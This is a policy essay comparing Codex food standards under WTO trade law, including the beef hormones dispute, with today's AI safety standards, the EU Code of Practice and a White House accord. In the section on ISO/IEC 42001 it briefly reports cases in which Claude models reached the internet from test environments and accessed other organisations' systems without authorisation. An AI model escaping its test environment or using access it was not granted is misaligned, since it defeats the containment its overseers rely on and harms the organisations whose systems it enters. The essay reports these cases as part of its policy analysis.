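The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that the ban was protectionist, so the EU did not lose on that ground. It found that Europeans had been genuinely anxious about cancer and drug abuse, and pointed out that European farmers could not use the hormones either. The panel had thought the ban protectionist partly because the EU allowed unlimited residues of carbadox, a growth promoter for piglets that JECFA considered carcinogenic. The EU had a surplus of beef but not of pork, so the panel suspected that the hormone ban was meant to protect beef farmers.

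A government can therefore break the SPS Agreement even when it sincerely wants to protect health and applies the same law to its own farmers. Defenders of the agreement would reply that a government's sincerity is not evidence of a risk, and that a tribunal can examine a risk assessment much more easily than a government's motives.

### Sanctions, a second ban and a beef quota

The EU missed its deadline to comply. The WTO can authorise the winning side to raise tariffs on the loser's goods by an amount that matches the lost trade, but it cannot fine a member or strike down its law.

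The two sides disagreed about that amount. In its WTO arbitration, Canada asked for 75 million Canadian dollars a year, while the EU put the loss at 3.5 million at most. The final figures were 11.3 million Canadian dollars for Canada and 116.8 million US dollars for the United States. The sanctions began on 26 July 1999, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

Both countries imposed 100% duties on selected European products, from Roquefort cheese to mustard (Manitoba Co-operator, *WTO says beef hormone ban still unfounded*, 2008). The makers of these products had nothing to do with the ban, and the duties gave North American ranchers no access to the European market. The EU's economy was large enough to bear the cost easily.

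The EU then tried to give the ban a better legal basis. It commissioned new studies and in 2003 adopted a directive that banned one hormone, oestradiol, permanently and the other five provisionally. The permanent ban relied on a new risk assessment under Article 5.1, and the provisional bans on Article 5.7. The EU announced that it now complied and asked for the sanctions to end. The United States and Canada disagreed, but neither asked the WTO to review the new law, so in 2004 the EU brought its own cases against the sanctions.

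*Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* (Böckenförde, 2008) calls the panel's findings in these cases "bizarre and internally contradictory". The panel found that the new ban was still illegal, but that the United States and Canada had broken the rules by continuing their sanctions without a new ruling against it. In October 2008 the Appellate Body reversed much of this. It held that a country cannot end sanctions simply by declaring that it now complies, so the sanctions could continue until the WTO had settled the question. It also found that the panel had made errors in judging the new ban. The Appellate Body did not have enough established facts to rule on the ban itself, so it left both the ban and the sanctions in place and told the parties to start again, though all three declared victory.

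The appeal report, WTO's *United States* (2008), also limited the legal weight of a Codex standard in a dispute. Two of the scientists advising the panel had helped with the JECFA evaluations that the EU was disputing, and the Appellate Body held that consulting them had been unfair to the EU. It rejected the panel's view that a government needs a "critical mass" of new evidence to call the science insufficient under Article 5.7 when a Codex standard exists. It held that panels should ask whether a government's assessment rested on respectable science and coherent reasoning, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

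No tribunal ruled on whether the new ban satisfied these tests, because the parties settled. In 2009 the EU agreed to open a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle that had not received growth hormones. The quota began at 20,000 tonnes a year and later rose to 45,000, while the United States reduced its sanctions and ended them in 2011. Canada made a similar deal that year.

Other countries could use the quota too, and exporters such as Australia and Uruguay took a growing share of it. After the United States threatened to bring back the sanctions, a 2019 agreement reserved 35,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years.

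The ban survived all of this. *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, still lists the case as "pending". The United States won its case in 1998, but it eventually obtained better access only for beef that met the European rule. Ranchers who wanted to use the quota had to raise cattle without the hormones.

### Why the standard works as a ceiling

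Only governments can bring WTO cases, and they normally do so for their exporters. A country's legal risk therefore depends mainly on whether its rules keep foreign food out.

| National rule compared with Codex | Legal position | Who abroad would complain? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Lawful if a risk assessment supports it | Exporters whose food it excludes |
| Same | Presumed lawful | Hardly anyone |
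| Weaker | Possibly in breach of Article 3.1 | Hardly anyone |
| No rule | Little or nothing to challenge | Nobody |

Suppose a country allows ten times as much of a pesticide in rice as Codex does. Foreign exporters can sell there more easily than they could under the Codex limit, so their governments have no reason to sue. The country's own consumers have a grievance but cannot bring a case. Neighbouring countries worried about its rice can turn it away at the border, but if their limits are stricter than Codex's, they may have to defend those limits.

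It is also unclear whether a case against a lax country would succeed. Norway, a third party in the hormones dispute, argued that governments may choose "a more lenient approach or a more stringent approach". The Appellate Body's reading of "based on" leaves room for weaker limits too. SPS rulings have concerned governments that restricted imports, including Australia over salmon, Japan over apples and the EU over genetically modified crops.

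The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the law does not presume strict rules to be illegal. The burden is mostly practical, because a strict government needs an assessment that fits the specific substance, food and risk, while a lax government needs nothing unless somebody challenges it.

That burden varies greatly between countries. The EU has its own food safety agency and can withstand losing a case. A small importing country may have few toxicologists, and the threat of tariffs from a large trading partner is much more serious for it. Copying Codex is the easiest way for such a country to avoid a dispute. This may be partly why Bangladesh and Myanmar matched all 82 Codex limits for rice, although they might have copied them anyway to save work.

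Governments feel most of the pressure outside tribunals. Under Article 5.8, an exporting country can ask for an explanation of any measure that restricts its trade and is not based on an international standard. Governments have also raised more than 500 complaints in the WTO's SPS Committee since 1995. Nobody can easily count the strict rules that governments dropped, or never proposed, because they expected such a complaint. International standards may therefore have limited national law more than the small number of rulings suggests, but there is no good measure of how much more.

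### The case for the link

The most direct defence of the SPS Agreement is that strict rules can survive it. In 2019 the Appellate Body reversed a ruling against the restrictions South Korea had placed on Japanese seafood after the Fukushima nuclear accident, and South Korea kept them. The agreement also lets a government choose a very low level of risk, as long as it supports its measures in the way the agreement requires.

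The agreement also exposes some real protectionism. Australia, for example, banned imports of fresh salmon because they might carry fish diseases, but it admitted herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as much risk. Canada challenged the salmon ban, and in 1998 the Appellate Body found that it was a disguised restriction on trade. Without the agreement's duties to assess risks and treat similar ones consistently, Canada would have had little basis for its case beyond suspicion.

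Before 1995, a government could also block a trade case against itself. The EU did this in the 1980s when the United States first tried to bring the hormone ban before technical experts, and the United States responded with tariffs it set itself. The later sanctions followed a ruling, and arbitrators decided their size. They allowed Canada less than a sixth of what it had asked for, so the system also restrained complaining governments.

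Codex limits give poorer exporters a known target. A farmers' association in a developing country cannot easily follow the pesticide residue rules of 20 markets, but it can plan around one published limit and ask its government to object when an importer is stricter without a reason. The benefit is limited because several of the largest markets apply very low default limits to pesticides they have not reviewed. A Codex limit helps only if importers accept it or the exporter's government is willing to challenge them.

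These arguments justify the agreement as a check on import restrictions, but not as a means of raising safety, because it puts no comparable pressure on governments that protect their consumers too little. A ceiling at the Codex limit does little harm if a careful regulator would have chosen the same limit, but if the limit is based on old toxicology, the ceiling makes the mistake harder for a national regulator to correct.

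### What the link did to Codex

The negotiators of the SPS Agreement relied on Codex for food standards instead of creating a new body. The political scientist Tim Büthe, who studied the agreement's origins in *The Globalization of Health and Safety Standards* (2008), analysed it as a delegation of regulatory authority to existing organisations. Codex had developed its procedures for giving advice. After 1995 it used the same procedures, including consensus that its rules did not define, simple majority votes and chairs appointed by host governments, to write texts that could affect rulings in trade disputes.

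*Negotiating International Food Standards* (2005), a qualitative study by Frode Veggeland and Svein Ole Borgen, compared how members behaved in Codex before and after the change. It found that governments took the work more seriously afterwards and brought trade interests and positions from the WTO into it. Members also argued more about general principles, such as the role of precaution, because the wording might matter in a later dispute. In *Authority and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2006), the legal scholar Michael Livermore drew on legal analysis and theories of democratic deliberation to argue that the new legal weight made it harder for Codex to work as a forum for open discussion.

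The votes on growth promoters are a rough measure of participation. In 1991, 48 of 138 members (about 35%) voted or abstained on the hormone limits. In 1995, 69 members did. In 2023, 148 of 189 members (about 78%) took part in the vote to adopt limits for zilpaterol.

The WTO link was only one cause of the higher attendance. Since 2004, a trust fund run by FAO and WHO has helped delegates from poorer countries attend, and governments may make a special effort to attend when a vote is controversial.

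The evidence on conflict is harder to interpret. Members had fought over hormones before the SPS Agreement existed. After 1995, the mad cow crisis and the arguments over genetically modified food would have made food standards more contentious even without the agreement. A study comparing the years before and after 1995 cannot fully separate the agreement's effect from these other causes.

There is clearer evidence that governments became more cautious about the legal effects of Codex texts. In the hormones case, the EU argued that the WTO panel should disregard standards whose negotiators had not known they would become "binding". The panel refused, and after that no government could safely treat a Codex text as mere advice. This may help explain Britain's attempt in 2023 to attach a footnote to the zilpaterol limits, and many of the formal reservations that governments now enter. A government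 that expects to defend a stricter rule has good reason to record its disagreement before the standard is adopted. Legal weight gave governments more reason to take part in Codex, but also more reason to resist strong texts they might once have let through.

### Enforcement without an appeal court

The Appellate Body has not been able to hear appeals since December 2019. The United States blocked new appointments because it thought the body had exceeded its powers, and the number of members fell below the three needed to hear a case. The last member left in November 2020.

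Panels still hear disputes, but a losing government can now prevent their rulings from taking effect by appealing. According to the note at the front of the 1997 WTO panel report, members must adopt a panel report within 60 days unless they all agree not to or one side appeals, in which case they cannot consider the report until the appeal is over. The appeals tribunal has no judges, so an appeal never ends, the report never becomes binding, and the WTO cannot use it to authorise sanctions.

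Governments that lose food cases sometimes accept the ruling and sometimes appeal. In 2022 a panel upheld Mexico's complaint about Costa Rica's restrictions on avocados, and Costa Rica accepted the ruling. In December 2024 another panel found that Panama's restrictions on Costa Rican products, including dairy, beef and pineapples, broke the SPS Agreement. Panama appealed the following month, which left Costa Rica unable to enforce the ruling.

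Some governments have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The arrangement began in 2020, and its members include the EU, Canada, China, Brazil, Australia and Japan. A Canadian complaint about a European food rule could therefore still lead to a final decision. The United States has not joined, so a complaint by or against it has no such guarantee.

For large economies, the loss of a working Appellate Body is smaller than it appears, because enforcement was already weak. The Appellate Body was working throughout the hormones dispute, yet the EU still had its ban in place more than a decade after losing, when the parties negotiated the quota. Large economies can also retaliate without the WTO's permission. In 2021 the EU changed its law to allow countermeasures when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing.

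Smaller exporters have lost more because their tariffs do little damage to a large market, so they counted more on governments to comply with a final ruling. They can still cite Codex in the SPS Committee, and many importers will still follow its limits because they have no better ones. But if a large importer outside the arbitration arrangement refuses to change a rule, a small exporter may win its case and still have no way to make the ruling binding.

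## What do AI standards now require of developers?

AI has no equivalent of the Codex residue limits. The international AI standards now in use mostly require a company to have procedures for finding and handling risks. A developer can follow them and still release a dangerous model, as long as it has documented its decision. The most demanding rules for advanced AI are in a European code of practice, which is backed by a binding law, the EU's AI Act, though it is not formally a standard.

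### The committee and its experts

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Their committee on information technology created it in 2017, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). It covers AI terminology, data, trustworthiness and applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 has published 45 standards, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page by the distributor iTeh Standards.

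The committee's members are national standards bodies with one vote each. Their votes are subject to the two-thirds and one-quarter thresholds that apply to all ISO and IEC standards. The organisers expected more than 35 of these bodies and over 250 experts at the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation, runs the secretariat. ISO lists 29 outside organisations that can contribute but not vote, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the WTO.

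National bodies vote on drafts written by experts they appoint to SC 42's working groups. Under ISO and IEC rules, these experts act in a personal capacity, as JECFA's scientists do, but in standards work the expert's employer usually pays for the time and travel. An engineer at an AI company can therefore help write the requirements for AI companies. This is normal in standards work and often useful, because few outsiders know how the products are built and tested. In Codex, government delegations negotiate the text, and companies take part as observers or as advisers to a delegation.

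### ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that companies certify against

SC 42's best-known text is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. A company can hire a certification body to check and certify its system.

Clause 6.1 contains the central requirements. The organisation must set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It must then define a risk assessment process that would give consistent results if repeated, and estimate each risk's likelihood and its potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and society. After choosing how to treat the risks, it must compare its choices with a list of 38 controls in an annex and justify including or leaving out each control. Management must approve the treatment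 plan and accept the remaining risk.

One of the 38 controls, on testing, requires the organisation to define and document measures for verifying and validating an AI system, and to specify criteria for using them. It does not prescribe a test or a pass mark.

ISO/IEC 42001 does fairly well on two of the four conditions for a real safety requirement. An auditor can check compliance by reading records and interviewing staff, and a company that fails loses a certificate that its customers may demand. The standard only half meets the first condition, because it clearly requires a process but lets the company decide the level of safety. It does worst on the second condition, because although it would exclude a company that assesses nothing, it is hard to name a model that it would keep off the market.

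Suppose a developer's tests show that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen. The developer records the risk as high and adds a filter that blocks most such requests, and its management accepts the remaining risk. An auditor could find every document in order. HACCP, the food safety system, is also a process requirement, but a business using it must set a measurable limit at each critical control point, such as a cooking temperature, which is often specified in food law, and show that the limit controls the hazard.

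Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases the company reported in 2026, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. These cases do not necessarily mean the certificate was a mistake, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not prohibit such an outcome and an organisation decides which activities its management system covers. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence of how the models would behave would have misread it.

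### Guidance on risk, and a test without a pass mark

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, applies ISO's general risk management advice to AI. It is guidance, as its title indicates (Schirn, 2026, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*). ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and this standard uses "should". For instance, it recommends that an organisation specify how much and what kind of risk it is prepared to take to pursue its objectives.

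A company could ignore this advice without breaching anything, so the text fails all four conditions. It could still help a firm starting from nothing, because its annexes list common sources of AI risk and link risk management to the stages of a system's life.

In April 2026, Singapore proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for two ways of testing generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Benchmarking gives a system a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave. According to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the standard should make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

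The standard has no final text to assess yet, and ISO restricts working documents to registered users. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives its designation as "AWI TS", an approved work item that will become a technical specification. ISO and IEC use this lower grade of document for subjects that are still developing. The title, given in Digital Policy Alert's *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems*, also suggests a narrow scope, since a model that operates a computer or writes to other people's websites does much more than turn one text into another.

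If 42119-8 fulfils its stated aim, it will resemble the laboratory methods that Codex recommends for measuring residues. A test method alone does not keep any product off the market, so the standard would fail the second and fourth conditions. It could still help a regulator that wanted to set a limit, because a limit is of little use if two laboratories get different results for the same model.

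### The American project on frontier risk

None of these texts deals specifically with the most capable models, but in June 2026 ANSI announced an American project that does. INCITS, a committee that ANSI accredits to write information technology standards, is developing *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI* (project 594202x). According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the framework will cover the most advanced general-purpose systems and their risks to public safety and security, including new cyber and biological threats. It is meant to cover all of risk management, starting with identifying risks.

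ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. The announcement quotes support for the work from Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS AI committee and runs a company called Certient AI, and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Meserole also moderated a session on the subject at ANSI's summit in July. ANSI had announced speakers for the session from Microsoft, the University of California, Berkeley, and the US government's standards institute, NIST.

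The published record of that session, in ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), gives no date for a draft or a ballot. Speakers discussed several problems the drafters are struggling with, including how capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards apply) could substitute for data on harm that does not yet exist, how abstract a standard must be to stay relevant as the technology changes, and how to certify systems that developers keep updating.

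The standard's force depends partly on how specific its requirements are. A requirement to "evaluate relevant dangerous capabilities" will still make sense in ten years, but two developers could do very different things and both claim to comply. A requirement to run a specific set of tests is much easier to enforce but may be out of date within months.

The finished INCITS standard would be voluntary, but California law might still require the largest developers to explain publicly how they used it. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires them to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards.

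### Europe's standards and the law that waited for them

In Europe the link between standards and law is much closer. The AI Act puts duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It describes these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, though using the standard is voluntary. Trade law makes a similar presumption for food rules that conform to Codex, but it protects governments rather than companies.

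The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025 (request M/593). Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed that deadline. A newsletter by Adam Leon Smith lists the reasons given for the delay: the subject was complex, the timetable was tight, the committee was one of the largest and most diverse in memory, and the AI Act contained requirements that existing international standards did not address. European drafters therefore could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

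In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the package also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. Even so, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, several standards are now expected by April 2027, and the Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case of further delays.

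The delay in the standards led to a change in the law. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, mentions both the late standards and the slow naming of national authorities. In June 2026 the Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The aim, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), was to make sure that the necessary standards were in place.

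Relying on standards to complete a law has a serious weakness, because a late standard can delay the law's duties. The postponement had wide support because it is unfair to expect companies to meet a vague duty without guidance. But it also meant that companies got 16 more months without the duty because JTC 21 had not finished its text. A company that disliked the AI Act could have gained from slow drafting without ever arguing for a weak standard. The delay need not have been deliberate, since JTC 21 had plenty of honest reasons to be late. The Commission had first proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline. The Parliament's text sets fixed dates instead, which at least removes the incentive for further delay.

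### The Code of Practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, and for these the EU used a Code of Practice rather than waiting for a standards committee. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from more than a thousand participants, and finished in July 2025 after about ten months. The process did not require a two-thirds vote. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

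Under that chapter, a developer must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The developer must report serious incidents by set deadlines, which range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries to health.

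Nearly all of these are process requirements, but several are definite enough for an official to check whether a report arrived or an outside evaluation took place. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties behind it in the AI Act are compulsory. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The requirements are weakest on the second condition, because the developer still proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that choice, but much depends on how willing its staff are to do so.

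The Code has had at least some effect on what companies publish. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how the company handles risks such as cyberattacks, responds to California's law and also cites the Code.

Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard for these models exists. Following that standard would create a presumption of compliance, which following the Code does not. A standards committee could therefore replace rules that independent experts wrote with rules that industry experts had a larger part in writing. The Commission could refuse to recognise a weak standard, but it would have to resist companies asking for the greater legal certainty a standard would give them.

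### The White House accord

The newest American commitments did not come from a standards body at all. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
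2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published them after a meeting with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board review by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

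The White House describes the January commitment as "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This appears to mean that each company writes its own minimum, so there could be six different ones. However, the companies agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may produce a common text. The accord also says that companies should make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is a requirement about what the product does, and it is more concrete than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But it has no test, and the accord does not specify what happens to a model that fails.

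The agreement creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding. A company that publicly promises an audit and never has one would face embarrassment and possibly a claim under consumer protection law, but nobody has a specific power to enforce the agreement.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for leaving open who may audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits, and a firm might audit controls it had helped to design. Schellman sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these questions open. SC 42 has already written ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence and impartiality of bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The signatories could adopt something similar.

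The table compares the three main sets of AI requirements with a Codex residue limit that a country has written into its law.

| Text | Who decides what is acceptable? | Who checks? | What does failure cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | A certification body that the company hires | The certificate |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The AI Office and, for many models, outside evaluators | Possible fines under the AI Act |
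| White House accord | The developer | An auditor that the developer hires, and its own board | Nothing specified |
| Residue limit in national law | Governments, on expert advice | Public inspectors | The shipment, and often a penalty |

### Does industry write its own rules?

Critics make two charges against this system: that companies dominate the drafting, and that the resulting texts certify paperwork instead of safety.

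In Europe, some figures support the first charge. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. According to the European Ombudsman's account of a complaint about the process, the Commission met the complainant that month to discuss the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts. Much of the imbalance is due to money, because drafting a standard takes years of meetings. A large company can pay several people to attend, while a consumer group may struggle to send one.

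Companies hold most of the seats, but this does not prove that they weakened the texts. The experts' employers compete with each other, and some would profit from strict rules because they sell audits or safety tools. To find out, an outsider would have to compare successive drafts and see who asked for which change. Outsiders cannot do this for JTC 21 because all its ongoing projects are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Codex has had bitter disputes, but it publishes its session reports, including governments' reservations, so outsiders can find out what the disputes were about. It also gives its standards away free, while ISO sells most of its own.

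The second charge is easier to support, since ISO/IEC 42001 is designed to certify a management system. Developers' own published frameworks, which describe their dangerous-capability thresholds and safeguards, have a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that they work better as internal tools than as a means of holding companies to account. Much of the wording leaves the developer discretion, so a regulator cannot verify compliance, and some frameworks put off specifying safeguards. The study also found that higher scores were achievable, judging by what other developers already do, so the state of the science does not fully explain the weakness.

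### The case for starting with process

Defenders of the current standards reply that nobody can yet write good numerical limits for AI. A residue limit works because chemists agree on how to measure the residue and toxicologists can relate a dose to a harm. Both steps are uncertain for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, describes "baselining" as an open question. Baselining means choosing what to compare a model with, such as a search engine or the models already on sale, when estimating how much risk it adds. A limit set too early might be based on the wrong measurement, and companies would then train their models to meet it.

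Process rules can be adapted from other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats traditional risk management as a useful framework for AI, even though the paper focuses on unsolved problems. A University of Oxford memo, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), compares established risk management standards with developers' own frameworks to find what each can adopt from the other. Developers' frameworks contain capability thresholds, which the ISO texts lack, while ISO/IEC 42001 includes regular audits and clear responsibilities, which many frameworks lack. Process rules also require companies to keep records, which a regulator could later use to set limits.

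This is a good argument against setting numerical limits too early, but a weaker defence of the current standards. The Code of Practice shows that a process requirement can be definite even while measurement is poor. For example, a standard can require a developer to have an outside evaluator test the model and send the results to the regulator before release, even if no one knows what score is safe. SC 42 could have written requirements of that kind for developers of the most capable models. Instead, it wrote one standard for every organisation that makes or uses AI, from hospitals to chatbot companies, and a standard that has to fit all of them can require little of any of them.

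The promise that the standard will be tightened later may also not be kept. When Codex cut its emulsifier levels in July 2026, members had numbers to lower and new data to justify the change. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such numbers, so tightening it would mean adding a new kind of requirement. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first review of this one is due by 2028. By then, companies that have paid for certificates may resist stricter requirements. Others may support them, for the same reason German carmakers supported tighter emission limits.

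### Does certification change what companies do?

ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so older standards of the same type provide more useful evidence. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a management standard for workplace safety. These workplaces were safer than similar ones before they sought certification, so selection explains part of the difference. But their injury and illness cases also fell by about a fifth afterwards, so the standard seems to have prevented some injuries even though it set no limit on them.

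That result should make critics of process standards more cautious, although it may not apply to AI. Workplace injuries are common, and employers were already counting them for the government, so a manager could see whether a new procedure worked. The harms that matter most in advanced AI are rare or have not happened yet, so a developer could follow its procedures for years without learning whether they would prevent a catastrophe. Certification might do more for frequent problems, such as models that go beyond their authorised tasks, if companies counted those incidents consistently.

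The way companies choose and pay auditors also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited but hired the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited responded by polluting less.

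The Gujarat experiment depended on a legal limit and on readings that a second technician could repeat. The White House accord has neither, and its six signatories will hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

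## Would trade law bind governments to an AI safety standard?

World trade law already covers some AI rules, but it would not require any government to adopt an AI safety standard. At most, a government that chose to regulate AI would have to base its rules on the international standard or be ready to justify departing from it. This duty applies only to goods, but people use most advanced AI as an online service.

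### From the SPS Agreement to the TBT Agreement

The SPS Agreement, which gave Codex its legal weight, deals only with pests, diseases that animals or plants carry, and additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, drink and animal feed. A law about chatbots would fall outside this list, even though someone might use a chatbot to make a pathogen.

The TBT Agreement has no such list. It covers mandatory rules about products (technical regulations), voluntary standards, and procedures for checking that products comply. A rule is a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, sets characteristics for it, and is mandatory. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) considers whether the EU's AI Act meets this test and leaves the question open.

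Whether trade law would bind governments probably depends on the type of requirement. A cap on how often a model gives usable help with weapons looks like a product characteristic, while a duty to keep a risk register concerns the company. In a 2014 ruling on the EU's ban on seal products, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a production method falls under the TBT Agreement only if it has a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics, and it declined to draw the line more exactly. Many of the process requirements in current AI rules may therefore lie outside the agreement.

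### Three clauses for regulators

Three clauses of the TBT Agreement, which forms part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, matter most here:

- Article 2.2: A technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. The objectives named include national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and human health or safety.
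- Article 2.4: Where a relevant international standard exists, or is about to, governments must use it as a basis for their technical regulations. They may depart from it if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve their objective.
- Article 2.5: A technical regulation that pursues one of the named objectives, and is in accordance with a relevant international standard, enjoys a presumption that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complaining country can try to rebut this.

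Article 2.4 applies only to governments that regulate. A country with no AI rules has no regulations to base on the standard, so it cannot breach the clause.

The exception for "ineffective or inappropriate" standards gives regulators considerable freedom to depart from international standards. A WTO panel applied it in 2011 to American meat labels showing where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The Codex labelling standard treated food as coming from the country where processing last changed its nature. Labels based on that rule could not give shoppers the same information, so the United States was free to depart from it. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to keep dangerous models off its market could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 would be ineffective, because a company can satisfy that standard and still release such a model. An AI standard that set a safety threshold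 for models to meet would be harder to set aside.

The clause lists "fundamental technological problems" as one possible reason for departing from a standard. Azevedo notes that no WTO tribunal has interpreted the phrase. A regulator might cite it to justify not using a test that newer models had made obsolete.

A strict AI regulator would have an easier time than a strict food regulator in one respect. The SPS Agreement, which covers food safety, requires a risk assessment for every measure, while the TBT Agreement, which would cover AI, only lists available scientific and technical information among the things to consider when judging a risk.

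The presumption in Article 2.5 is hard to obtain. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, a panel held that a regulation must match the standard more closely than Article 2.4 requires, and that a government relying on the presumption must prove that its regulation qualifies. Azevedo suggests that the AI Act might benefit from the presumption, since the EU has told the WTO that the Act's aims include consumer protection and health or safety. But the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, which are not among the named objectives, and several of its requirements have no counterpart in existing international standards.

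### When is a standard "international"?

Unlike the SPS Agreement, the TBT Agreement does not name a standards body. It defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 the WTO's TBT Committee, where all members discuss the agreement, adopted six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries' needs.

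In *EC–Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged a European rule that only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, could be sold as preserved sardines. A Codex standard allowed other species under names such as "Pacific sardines". The EU objected that Codex had not adopted the standard by consensus, but the Appellate Body ruled that the TBT Agreement also covers standards adopted without consensus. It required Peru to prove that the Codex standard was effective and appropriate, found that Peru had done so, and ruled against the EU. On this reasoning, an ISO standard would be covered even if nearly a quarter of the votes had gone against it.

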